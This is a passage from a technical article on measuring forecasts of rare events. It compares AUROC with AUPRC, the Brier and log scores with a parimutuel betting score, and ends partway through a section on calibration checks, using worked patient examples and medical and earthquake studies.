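With 99 non-events per event, this is 0.82/(0.82 + 0.0927 × 99), or 8.2%.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argued that ROC plots can deceive when events are rare because readers misinterpret specificity. A precision-recall curve directly shows the share of predicted events that occur. Many authors have further concluded that AUPRC is the better measure for rare events. The advice is still current. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, warns that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance and recommends precision-recall curves for such data.

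*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Ventura, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model for predicting which COVID-19 patients would need dialysis. Of 17,018 patients in Brazilian hospitals, 9.5% needed it. The model had an AUROC of 0.928, but at a 50% threshold it identified only 37% of the patients who needed dialysis. Much of this shortfall comes from the threshold. At 10%, the same model identified 84% of the patients who needed dialysis, and 40% of its "yes" forecasts were right, more than four times the base rate.

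Ventura and colleagues also complain that AUROC changes little when a model gets worse. One method of discarding survivors from the training data lowered the F1 of their model for deaths from 0.72 to 0.35, while AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.809. The fall in AUROC, which they call modest, means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 5.5% to 19.1%.

### What a change in the base rate does

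Suppose an evaluator tests MODEL on all 100 events but only one in 11 non-events, chosen at random, which raises the base rate to 10%. MODEL's AUROC stays at 0.88 because every group loses the same share of its non-events. Its average precision rises from 0.15 to 0.57, although it ranks the remaining patients in the same order as before.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with base rates of 1%, 10% and 50% (*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, 2024). They also tried to correct AUPRC by subtracting the base rate, dividing by it, or rescaling so that random forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 1. None of these corrections worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each model's curve. For instance, MODEL's average precision is 15 times the base rate in the original data and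 6 times the base rate in the thinned data.

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They argue that AUPRC is usually lower for rare events because it measures something else, not because AUROC is inflated. They object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and that it mixes discrimination with an indirect judgement about how serious errors are, since it leaves out the correct negatives. They also accept that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

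When the event is rare, AUROC can still make a forecaster look better than it is, because the data include many obviously safe cases. If 90,000 healthy people are added to the 10,000 patients and MODEL correctly gives them all 0%, its AUROC rises from 0.88 to 0.99. But its average precision stays at 0.15, and the hospital still calls in 918 patients unnecessarily to find 82 events.

Richardson and colleagues describe how, in studies that predict where a species lives, widening the map raises AUROC by adding places where the species plainly could not live. They consider this increase correct because the task has become easier. The average pair of cases is easier to rank, but the hard decisions are no easier than before. An AUROC from one population is therefore a poor guide to another with a different proportion of easy cases.

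### Which mistakes matter more

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed criticism of the advice to use AUPRC for rare events. They used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC is a better measure for such events. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The source these papers cited most often was Davis and Goadrich (2006), which says that precision-recall curves can be more informative for rare events, but not that the area under them is a better measure.

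Their theoretical argument begins by taking each event's forecast in turn as the threshold. If no two cases have the same forecast, then:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false-positive rate / share of all cases forecast "yes")

Both averages are over the events, and the only difference that depends on the model is that one divides by the share of cases on the "yes" list. For MODEL, that share is 2% at the highest threshold and 100% at the lowest, so a given false-positive rate counts 50 times as much at the highest threshold as at the lowest.

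Suppose a model gives all 10,000 patients different forecasts and ranks a non-event just above an event. Swapping the two puts one more pair in the right order, which raises AUROC by 1/990,000 wherever the two are in the list. If they were first and second, the swap raises average precision by 0.005. If they were 999th and 1,000th, with 81 other events ranked above them, it raises average precision by less than 0.000001.

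McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a higher mistake always raises AUPRC more than correcting a lower one, but there are exceptions. In a list of ten, suppose the top four cases are non-events, followed by four events, a non-event and an event. Swapping the fourth and fifth cases corrects the upper mistake and raises one event's positive predictive value from 1/5 to 1/4. Swapping the ninth and tenth corrects the lower one and raises another event's value from 5/10 to 5/9, a slightly larger gain. This can happen only where the positive predictive value rises further down the list, so the theorem is a fair guide for models that put most of their events near the top.

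AUPRC favours the top of the list, which can be unfair to a group with a much lower base rate than another, because few of its members will be near the top. McDermott and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated in the low-rate group and that group's base rate is close enough to zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly reorder two members of the high-rate group. Someone who chooses models by AUPRC may therefore pick those that improve only for the high-rate group.

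They tested this with simulated groups that had base rates of 5% and 1%. In one experiment, they repeatedly made the single correction that most improved either AUROC or AUPRC. In a more realistic one, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways at each step and kept the best version. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with more events, and in the shuffling experiment the ranking within the 1% group got worse. The datasets were tiny, though, and with 100 members per group in the shuffling experiment, the 1% group had only about one event.

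The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained many models on four public datasets and compared how well each model ranked people of different sexes and races. Where the groups had similar base rates, the results were mixed. AUPRC favoured the high-rate group more when the gap in base rates was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute. In all eight, the base rates differed by much less than the factor of five in the simulations.

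McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when the forecast's use is unknown, or when misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening, because the mistakes that matter are then low on the list. AUROC gives those mistakes no extra weight, so its only advantage in screening is that, unlike AUPRC, it does not give more weight to mistakes near the top.

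Later work has defended AUPRC on narrower grounds. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of an uncommon heart condition, used average precision to choose between models and gives two reasons. The first is that a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases. This argument is based on how the tool is used and is compatible with McDermott's theory. The second is that average precision is more demanding when events are rare. This is less persuasive, because a measure on which all models score lower is not necessarily better at finding the best one.

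Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, examined how well AUROC and AUPRC identify the better of two similar models despite random variation between samples. He simulated 10,000 cases at base rates from 1% to 50%, improving the models by raising the scores of all events equally. AUROC usually separated the models better, and AUPRC did so only for excellent models (AUROC of 0.95) at base rates of 20% or less. For a weak model of hospital readmission, with an AUROC of 0.65 and a base rate of 9%, the smallest difference detectable with AUROC was a little over half the size of the smallest detectable with AUPRC. Even an evaluator who cares most about AUPRC may therefore do better to use AUROC to search for better models, although real models may not improve as uniformly as Beam assumed.

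### When the order is what matters

Ranking is the right target when there is a fixed number of places to fill. Flores and colleagues give the example of intensive-care beds, where admitting one patient can mean turning away another. If a hospital has 200 places, MODEL, HALVED and REBALANCED all select the same 200 patients, and 50 of those patients have the event. The errors in HALVED and REBALANCED don't affect this selection, but they matter when the hospital compares each probability with a threshold, as the clinic with the 3% threshold did.

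The number of places also affects which ranking is best. For example, a second model might combine MODEL's top two groups into one group of 1,000 patients with 82 events, but rank the remaining patients better, with the other 18 events among the next 2,000 patients and none among the last 7,000. The second model would have a higher AUROC than MODEL (0.93 against 0.88) but a lower average precision (0.07 against 0.15). With 200 places, filled at random from its top group, the second model would find about 16 events, against MODEL's 50. With 3,000 places, it would find all 100, and MODEL would find about 86.

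An evaluator who knows the number of places needs neither area. Flores and colleagues recommend measuring the share of events among the cases that would get a place. They associate AUROC with situations where the number is unknown or varies. AUROC then averages over many possible thresholds, but the model's own forecasts determine the weights. A formula from the statistician David Hand expresses a calibrated model's AUROC as an average loss over thresholds equal to its forecasts. With MODEL, 90% of the weight falls on a threshold few hospitals would choose, 0.2%, at which a miss counts as much as 499 false alarms.

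Partial AUROC is a compromise that uses only part of the ROC curve, often the part where the false-positive rate is at most 10%. Richardson and colleagues favour it for users who care mainly about the top of the list, because it does not change with the base rate. They compared two models that predict which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The full AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.87, but the partial AUROCs differed by 0.07.

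The cut-off needs care when events are rare. Richardson and colleagues suggest the 10% version to a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. A 10% false-positive rate would allow nearly 10,000 false alarms, so most of that area concerns antibodies the researcher could never test. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUROC altogether for medical decisions. They argue that a rule such as "at least 90% sensitivity" can imply very different risk thresholds depending on the base rate and the model's specificity.

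### Risks from counting simulated futures

Some new medical models produce forecasts too coarse to rank patients by their risk of a rare event. These models learn from health records to simulate how a patient's history might continue, one entry at a time. The forecast is the share of simulations in which the event happens. With 100 simulations, it can only be a whole-number percentage.

*Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each patient's forecast is the share of 100 simulations in which the event occurs. The event has a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so a patient at ten times the average risk has a true risk of 1 in 1,000. The chance that the event appears in none of her simulations is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. For an average patient, it is 99%. Usually both get a forecast of 0%, and the high-risk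 patient gets the higher forecast only 9.4% of the time. If ties count as half, as they do in AUROC, the two patients are ranked correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This happens even if the simulations reproduce the true risks perfectly, so a poor AUROC may mean only that there were too few simulations.

Solo and colleagues propose two remedies that use the probabilities the model computes while generating each future. At each step, SCOPE adds the probability that the next entry is the event to a running total, stopping if the event occurs. REACH prevents the event from occurring in the simulation but records the probability *p* it would have had at each step. The risk for that future is one minus the product of the (1 − *p*) terms. Both methods average the results over the simulations, and both give the correct risk on average if the model's probabilities are correct. They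 can also tell apart patients whose simulations never include the event. However, SCOPE's total can exceed 100%.

The researchers tested the methods on 11 outcomes in two sets of hospital records, measuring how much simulation each needed to stay within 0.01 of the AUROC from counting 100 simulated futures. The median reduction in simulation was between 2.5-fold and 3.4-fold. In one dataset, SCOPE needed 85 times less simulation for dangerously high sodium and dangerously low potassium. Both outcomes were rare, and counting was still improving at 100 futures, so its AUROC was easier to match. For admission to intensive care in the same dataset, neither method reduced the simulation needed. Doctors decide on these admissions, and the records usually contain signs of the decision beforehand, which leaves less uncertainty for the new methods to remove.

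## Scoring the probabilities with the Brier and log scores

AUROC and average precision cannot distinguish between MODEL, HALVED and REBALANCED, so an evaluator also needs a measure that uses the size of each probability. The two most common such measures are the Brier score and the log score, and both are strictly proper.

### The two formulas

Let *p* be the forecast probability and *y* the outcome (1 or 0). The scores for a single case are:

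Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Log score = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

An evaluator averages either score over all the cases, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives a patient a 4% chance of having the event. If she has it, the forecast's Brier score is 0.96², or 0.92, and its log score is 3.22. If she doesn't, the scores are 0.0016 and 0.041. The Brier score for one case can't exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit.

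Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He illustrated his score with ten real forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained three times, and the forecaster scored 0.19, whereas forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. These figures are twice what the modern formula gives, because Brier added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain".

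Brier also warned that a forecaster who gives only 0% and 100% probabilities, without the skill to justify them, is "fooling nobody but himself". By then, a group at the Weather Bureau had used the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed some of the early criticism to disappointment at how seldom the forecasters could predict rain with any confidence.

The log score is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1952. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) also credits Good, and proves by differentiation that the Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

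### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose the event's true probability is *q*. A forecast of *p* then has this expected Brier score:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The derivative with respect to *p* is −2*q*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *q*)*p*, which simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*). It is negative when the forecast *p* is below the true probability *q* and positive when it is above, so the expected score has its only minimum at *p* = *q*.

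The expected log score is:

−*q* ln(*p*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The derivative of the expected log score is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), or (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The denominator is positive for any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on whether *p* is above or below *q*. This derivative is 1/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) times the one for the Brier score. That factor is 2 at a forecast of 50% and about 500 at 0.1%, so the expected log score is far more sensitive than the expected Brier score to small changes in forecasts of rare events.

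The expected Brier score can also be written as *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and remains even when the forecast *p* equals the true probability *q*. The second is the penalty for a forecast that differs from *q*. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that an error of 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whether the forecast is too high or too low.

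The squaring in the Brier score matters because the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome is an improper score. Its expected value is *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). When the event is less likely than not, this value falls as *p* falls, so a forecast of zero always gets the best expected score. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include this result as an exercise. Among the 10,000 patients, ZERO, the least useful forecaster, has the lowest average absolute error at 0.0100, followed by HALVED at 0.0136, MODEL at 0.0172 and BASE RATE at 0.0198.

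Van Calster and colleagues list another improper measure, the discrimination slope, which is the average forecast for events minus the average for non-events. REBALANCED has a slope of 0.55 and MODEL has 0.13, because inflating all the probabilities widens the gap between the two averages.

### Scores and skill scores for the five forecasters

MODEL's forecasts equal the event frequencies, so a group with forecast *p* has an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). The bottom group contributes 9,000 × 0.002 × 0.998, or 18.0, to the total, the middle group 30.7 and the top group 37.5. The total of 86.2, divided by 10,000 patients, gives a score of 0.00862. HALVED's forecasts differ from the event frequencies by 0.001 in the bottom group, 0.02 in the middle and 0.125 at the top. Adding the square of the difference for each patient raises the score to 0.00896.

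A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference, here BASE RATE:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference's score)

It is 0 for a forecaster no better than the reference, 100% for perfect foresight, and negative for a forecaster worse than the reference.

| | Brier score | Brier skill | Log score | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL | 0.00862 | 12.9% | 0.0377 | 32.7% |
| HALVED | 0.00896 | 9.5% | 0.0398 | 28.9% |
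| BASE RATE | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.0560 | 0 |
| ZERO | 0.0100 | −1.0% | infinite | minus infinity |
| REBALANCED | 0.0899 | −808% | 0.345 | −516% |

MODEL ranks first and HALVED second on both scores. Last place differs because ZERO is only slightly worse than BASE RATE on the Brier score but infinitely worse on the log score. REBALANCED, which came first on balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation at a 50% threshold, is far behind BASE RATE on both scores.

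All five Brier scores are below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even a score that low can be poor when the event is rare. Forecasting a base rate of *b* every time scores *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 when half the cases are events, 0.09 at a base rate of 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. (The 2024 preprint by Van Calster and colleagues gives 0.09 for a prevalence of 1%, which is a misprint.) For a 1% event, a forecast can therefore improve on the base rate's score by at most 0.0099. REBALANCED's 0.0899 is nine times worse than forecasting the base rate here, though it would be about as good if the base rate were 10%.

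A skill score makes that comparison visible, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean the probabilities are wrong. MODEL's Brier skill of 12.9% may seem poor, yet its probabilities are exactly right. A higher score would require information that separates the patients within each group. The best possible score without that information is low because even in the top group, three in four patients don't have the event.

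When calculating a skill score, an evaluator should average the scores across patients before dividing by the reference's average. Calculating a skill score for each patient and then averaging them gives a badly improper measure. BASE RATE's Brier score is only 0.0001 when a patient has no event, so dividing by it magnifies errors on non-events almost ten thousand times more than errors on events. For a patient with a true risk of 4%, a forecast of about 0.0004% would get the best expected score.

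When the division is done last, the skill score ranks forecasters on the same cases in the same order as the raw score does. Van Calster and colleagues consider the Brier score useful for such comparisons but find that its value has no intuitive interpretation.

### Five misconceptions about the Brier score

Even the true probabilities have a Brier score above 0, unless outcomes are certain in advance. A score of 0 requires every forecast to be exactly 0% or 100% and correct, so a reported score of 0 should make a reader suspect an error. The belief that a perfect model scores 0 is the first of five mistaken beliefs about the Brier score that Hoessly collects from medical research.

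A model with a lower Brier score isn't always better. On the same cases, a worse model can get the lower score by luck. Comparing models across datasets fails even without luck, because the score depends so much on how predictable the outcomes are. Matching the base rates doesn't solve this. Hoessly compares populations in which half the people have the event. Perfect forecasts score 0.25 on average if everyone's risk is 50%, 0.17 if risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and 0 if half the people are certain to have the event and half are certain not to.

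The problem is worse when one event is much rarer than the other. In the preprint of the same article, Hoessly (2025) simulated outcomes from a model of osteoporosis, which 7% of people in the underlying survey had, and a model of smoking, which had a rate of 26%. Osteoporosis forecasts that were 10 percentage points too high typically scored 0.064, while exactly correct smoking forecasts scored 0.168. Someone comparing the raw scores would choose the osteoporosis forecasts, even though they more than doubled the average risk.

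A forecast can have a low Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. HALVED predicts 50 events and 100 occur, but its Brier score is only 4% higher than MODEL's. The score combines calibration with other things, so an evaluator has to split it into parts to see calibration separately.

The remaining two beliefs are mistaken because a model that scores close to the base-rate forecaster's *b*(1 − *b*) can still be useful, and a reasonable model can score above it. If most people have similar risks, even the true probabilities score close to *b*(1 − *b*), and chance can push their score above it. In the preprint's simulations with risks spread evenly between 0% and 20%, the true probabilities for 300 people scored worse than the observed base rate about 6% of the time.

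### Where the two scores disagree

Both scores are best on average when the forecast equals the true probability, but they measure the distance from it differently. Serafini and colleagues illustrate this with a true risk of 0.1%, comparable to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 around L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck the city in 2009. The next table shows, in millionths, how much worse several wrong forecasts score on average than a forecast of 0.1%.

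| Forecast | Extra Brier score | Extra log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.81 | 1,403 |
| 0.05% | 0.25 | 193 |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 307 |
| 0.3% | 4.00 | 903 |
| 1% | 81.00 | 6,738 |

If an event's true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.01% gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 0.3%, because it is closer in percentage points. The 0.3% forecast gets the better log score on average, because it is three times too high, while the 0.01% forecast is ten times too low.

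On average, the Brier score penalizes forecasts equally for being too high or too low by the same amount. Since a forecast can't go below zero, forecasting zero scores better than any forecast more than twice the true risk. In Hoessly's example, the true risk is 10%. Forecasting 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, while forecasting 25% has a worse one of 0.1125. Many people would still prefer the 25% forecast because it at least warns that the event can happen.

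Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may be the better choice for forecasts that feed an alarm system, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit situations in which overconfidence is less dangerous. This advice is sensible for forecasts near zero, but the log score does not always favour caution. In the table, a forecast ten times too high receives almost five times the penalty of one ten times too low. A better reason to use the log score for rare events is that it is sensitive to relative errors in small probabilities. HALVED gives 9,000 patients half their true risk. This error adds less than one millionth to its average Brier score, but it adds 0.00035 to its log score, about a sixth of the total gap between HALVED and MODEL.

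The summed log score also shows how probable a forecaster's predictions made the whole set of outcomes. If patients are treated as independent, that probability is *e* raised to the power of minus the sum. HALVED's sum is 21.4 higher than MODEL's, so the outcomes were about two billion times as probable under MODEL's forecasts as under HALVED's. The average scores differ by only 0.002 because the total difference is divided by 10,000 patients. This link to probability is one reason why statisticians fit so many models by minimising the log score, which machine-learning researchers call log loss or cross-entropy.

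### Forecasts of zero

ZERO's log score is infinite because it gave a 0% probability to 100 events that happened. A forecaster who gives the right probability in 9,999 cases but 0% to one patient who then has the event also gets an infinite score. The Korean solar flare forecasts mentioned earlier had an infinite log score for the same reason, though their Brier score was better than that of the forecasts from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193).

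Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected to treating a forecast of zero for something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". He also rejected the idea that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". The second objection is hard to accept in general for rare events, because a probability of 1% means ten times as many earthquakes or deaths as 0.1%, which can change what people should do. The first objection is stronger, because a typing error in the outcome data can produce an infinite log score. The score can also become infinite when a model estimates probabilities by counting simulated futures, gives a patient a probability of zero, and that patient then has the event.

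Evaluators often avoid infinite scores by clipping, which replaces every forecast below some small value with that value. The score then depends heavily on the value they choose. Clipping ZERO's forecasts at 0.1% gives a log score of 0.070, clipping at one in a million gives 0.138, and clipping at 10⁻¹⁵, a setting found in some software, gives 0.345. The last score is slightly worse than REBALANCED's and the other two are much better, so the clipping level determines which of these two forecasters comes last.

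Clipping also stops the log score from being strictly proper. With a limit of 0.1%, forecasts of 0.1%, 0.01% and zero all get the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to distinguish between them. The clipped score is still proper, because no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. For rare events, the limit should therefore be well below any risk that matters to the user, and the evaluator should announce it before seeing the results. It is better to ask forecasters not to submit zeros, since they know more than the evaluator about how small the risks are.

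Even without zeros, a few cases can have a large effect on the log score. One event with a forecast of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum, or 0.0014 to the average over 10,000 patients, which is two-thirds of the gap between MODEL and HALVED. On the Brier score, one case can add at most 0.0001 to that average. So the Brier score is safer when some outcomes may be miscoded, or when a few extreme forecasts matter less than the rest. The log score is more informative if small risks affect decisions. Reporting both scores shows whether the ranking depends on which one is used.

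### Both scores as averages over thresholds

Both scores can also be derived from decisions. Suppose a user acts when the forecast is at least *c*. As in the discussion of accuracy, a false alarm causes a loss of *c* and a miss causes a loss of 1 − *c*. Someone who knows the true probability *q* should then act exactly when *q* is at least *c*, because the average loss is (1 − *q*)*c* from acting and *q*(1 − *c*) from not acting, and the first is smaller when *q* is above *c*.

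Now suppose an evaluator doesn't know the user's threshold and averages the cost evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the event happens, a forecast of *p* leads to a miss at every threshold above *p*. The average cost is the integral of 1 − *c* from *p* to 1, which is (1 − *p*)²/2. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast leads to a false alarm at every threshold up to *p*. The average cost is the integral of *c* from 0 to *p*, which is *p*²/2. In both cases this is half the Brier score, so:

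Brier score = 2 × average cost over all thresholds

Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 when they state this result as a theorem. Dimitriadis and colleagues include it, as do Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. The factor can be checked with BASE RATE. At thresholds up to 1%, using it means treating everyone, which gives 99 false alarms per 100 patients. At higher thresholds, it means treating nobody, which gives one miss per 100. Its average cost over all thresholds is 0.00495, half its Brier score of 0.0099.

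For the log score, the evaluator weights the cost at each threshold by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) and adds up the results. If the event happens, the weighted cost of a miss is 1/*c*, which integrates from *p* to 1 to give −ln(*p*). If it doesn't happen, the weighted cost of a false alarm is 1/(1 − *c*), which integrates from 0 to *p* to give −ln(1 − *p*). These are the two parts of the log score, with no factor of 2 needed. Because the weights add up to infinity, the log score is a weighted total rather than an average.

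The derivation gives another proof that both scores are strictly proper. Forecasting the true probability *q* leads to the decision with the lowest expected loss at every threshold, so no other forecast can have a lower average score. A different forecast *p* leads to the wrong decision at every threshold between *p* and *q*. Both scores give those thresholds some weight, so *p* must have a higher average score.

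It also explains the disagreement at low probabilities. The Brier score gives thresholds between 10% and 50% more than 40 times the weight it gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. The log score gives the two ranges about the same weight. ZERO and BASE RATE lead to different decisions only at thresholds of 1% or less, so their Brier scores are almost equal.

HALVED leads to different decisions from MODEL in three ranges of thresholds, one for each group of patients:

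| Thresholds | Patients affected | Share of Brier gap | Share of log gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 9,000 | 0.3% | 16% |
| 2% to 4% | 800 | 9% | 30% |
| 12.5% to 25% | 200 | 90% | 54% |

For the clinic with a 3% threshold, only the middle row matters. Neither score gives that row most of the weight, and the Brier score gives it hardly any. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, criticise the Brier score as a guide to clinical value and show that its ranking of tests can change inappropriately with prevalence. According to Flores and colleagues, the objection is that averaging over all thresholds includes many that no clinician would consider. This also applies to the log score. An evaluator who knows the plausible range of thresholds can average over only that range.

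Schervish (1989) showed that practically every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of this kind. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss against the threshold, which they call a Murphy diagram. A forecaster whose curve is below another's at every threshold is better on every proper score and for every user. The solar flare forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat the Korean ones in this way. Neither the Korean nor the Dublin forecasts are better at every threshold, since the Brier and log scores rank them differently. Among the 10,000 patients, none of the other four forecasters has a lower average loss than MODEL at any threshold.

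Plaud and colleagues use the same formula to score models whose probabilities are hidden, such as some commercial language models. For each case, they draw a threshold at random and find out only whether the model's probability is above it. They multiply the resulting cost by the threshold's weight and average over the cases. This gives the right Brier or log score on average, but with extra random error. For MODEL, with thresholds drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the extra standard error in the Brier score would be about 0.0006, which is larger than the gap between MODEL and HALVED. With the log score, the extra error can become very large if the model is often confident and wrong.

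### A betting score that favours wrong forecasts

Earthquake researchers have used the parimutuel gambling score, which looks fair but can favour the wrong forecaster. It is named after the betting system in which winners share the pool. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability used it in some of its experiments, in which competing models forecast earthquakes for the cells of a map. The score was practical because it could compare different types of forecast and handle cells for which a forecaster had given no probability.

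In each cell, every forecaster bets one unit, putting *p* on an earthquake and 1 − *p* on no earthquake. Those who bet on what happened share the whole pool in proportion to their bets. If *m* is the average of all the forecasts, a forecaster's profit is:

*p*/*m* − 1 if there is an earthquake, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*) − 1 if there is not

Higher is better, and the profits in each cell add up to zero. Serafini and colleagues show that the expected profit, when the true probability is *q*, is:

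(*p* − *m*)(*q* − *m*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

If the average forecast *m* is higher than the true probability *q*, then *q* − *m* is negative, and the expected profit rises as the individual forecast *p* falls. The lowest forecast then has the highest expected profit, even if it is below *q*.

Suppose the true risk of an earthquake in each cell is 0.1% and three forecasters give 0%, 0.1% and 0.5%, for an average of 0.2%. When there is no earthquake, the first makes a profit of 0.0020 and the second 0.0010. When there is one, the first loses her whole unit and the second loses half of hers. Over many cells, the forecaster who says earthquakes are impossible makes an average profit of 0.0010 per cell, while the one who gives the true probability makes 0.0005.

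The forecaster who is right knows that the pool has too much money on an earthquake, so she would gain by betting more heavily against one. But her bets have to match her stated probability, so she can only do this by stating a lower probability. If the average forecast is too low, she gains by overstating the risk. The problem grows with the number of forecasters. Suppose there are ten, and nine of them, including one who is exactly right, average half the true risk. The tenth can then beat the one who is right with any forecast between the true risk and 5.5 times that risk.

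With only two forecasters, the score is proper and gives the same expected ranking as the Brier score. But researchers have also run two-player contests between each model and a fixed reference model and ranked the models by their profits, which brings the bias back. If the true risk is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, forecasting zero yields a higher expected profit than forecasting the true probability.

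Serafini and colleagues calculated how often this method would pick the wrong forecast. They took 10,000 cells with a true risk of 0.1% and compared the correct forecast with one that was a third of the true risk, using a reference forecast of 0.5%. A forecast won only if a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. With the betting score, the wrong forecast won 33% of the time and the correct one almost never. The correct forecast won 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the log score, and the wrong one won about once in 2,000 times with each. The remaining comparisons had no winner.

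They also tried a more realistic test, treating a five-year earthquake forecast for 8,993 cells covering Italy as the truth. A reference model with probabilities five times too high again made the betting score favour forecasts that were too low. The Brier and log scores don't have this problem, because a forecaster's score depends only on her own forecasts and the outcomes.

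## Checking calibration

The Brier and log scores rank HALVED below MODEL but don't show what is wrong with HALVED's probabilities. That takes separate checks of calibration, which matter whenever people act on the probabilities. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test on two million British patients of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. NICE Framingham had a marginally higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but its probabilities were too high. With a treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011, which was well calibrated.

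Medical statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the forecasts predict the right total number of events. Weak calibration also requires the right spread between high and low risks. Moderate calibration requires that events happen as often as predicted at every forecast value, and strong calibration requires that they do so in every kind of case.

### The total and the spread

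The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events that happened divided by the number expected, which is the sum of the forecasts. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts were too low on average. HALVED's forecasts sum to 50 and 100 events happened, so its ratio is 2. REBALANCED's forecasts sum to 2,328, so its ratio is about 0.04.

The next two checks come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the forecasts:

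ln(odds of the event) = *a* + *b* × ln(forecast odds)

The calibration intercept is the best-fitting value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1. Multiplying all the forecast odds by *e*<sup>*a*</sup> makes the adjusted probabilities add up to the number of events that occurred. The calibration slope is the best-fitting value of *b* when the regression fits both *a* and *b*. A calibrated forecaster has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

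| | Expected events | Observed-to-expected ratio | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| HALVED | 50 | 2 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| BASE RATE | 100 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| ZERO | 0 | infinite | undefined | undefined |
| REBALANCED | 2,328 | 0.04 | −4.60 | 1 |

REBALANCED's intercept of −4.60 divides its odds by 99, which exactly undoes the discarding of non-events. HALVED's intercept of 0.77 multiplies its odds by 2.15. The factor is above 2 because halving a probability more than halves the odds. For example, halving 25% cuts the odds from 1:3 to 1:7.

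The sign of the intercept is easy to misread. A positive value means the forecasts were too low, but *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* interprets it as overestimated risk. Some software also reports the *a* from the regression that fits the intercept and slope together. That *a* is the correction at a forecast of 50%, and few forecasts of a rare event are close to 50%.

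A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, with high-risk cases forecast too high and low-risk ones too low. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model learns random noise in its training data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 European and American patients and tested on 4,888 in Innsbruck. Its slope there was 0.63, so when the model gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differed by a factor of only about 4 (10 to the power of 0.63). Its intercept was −1.04, so its odds were also nearly three times too high overall.

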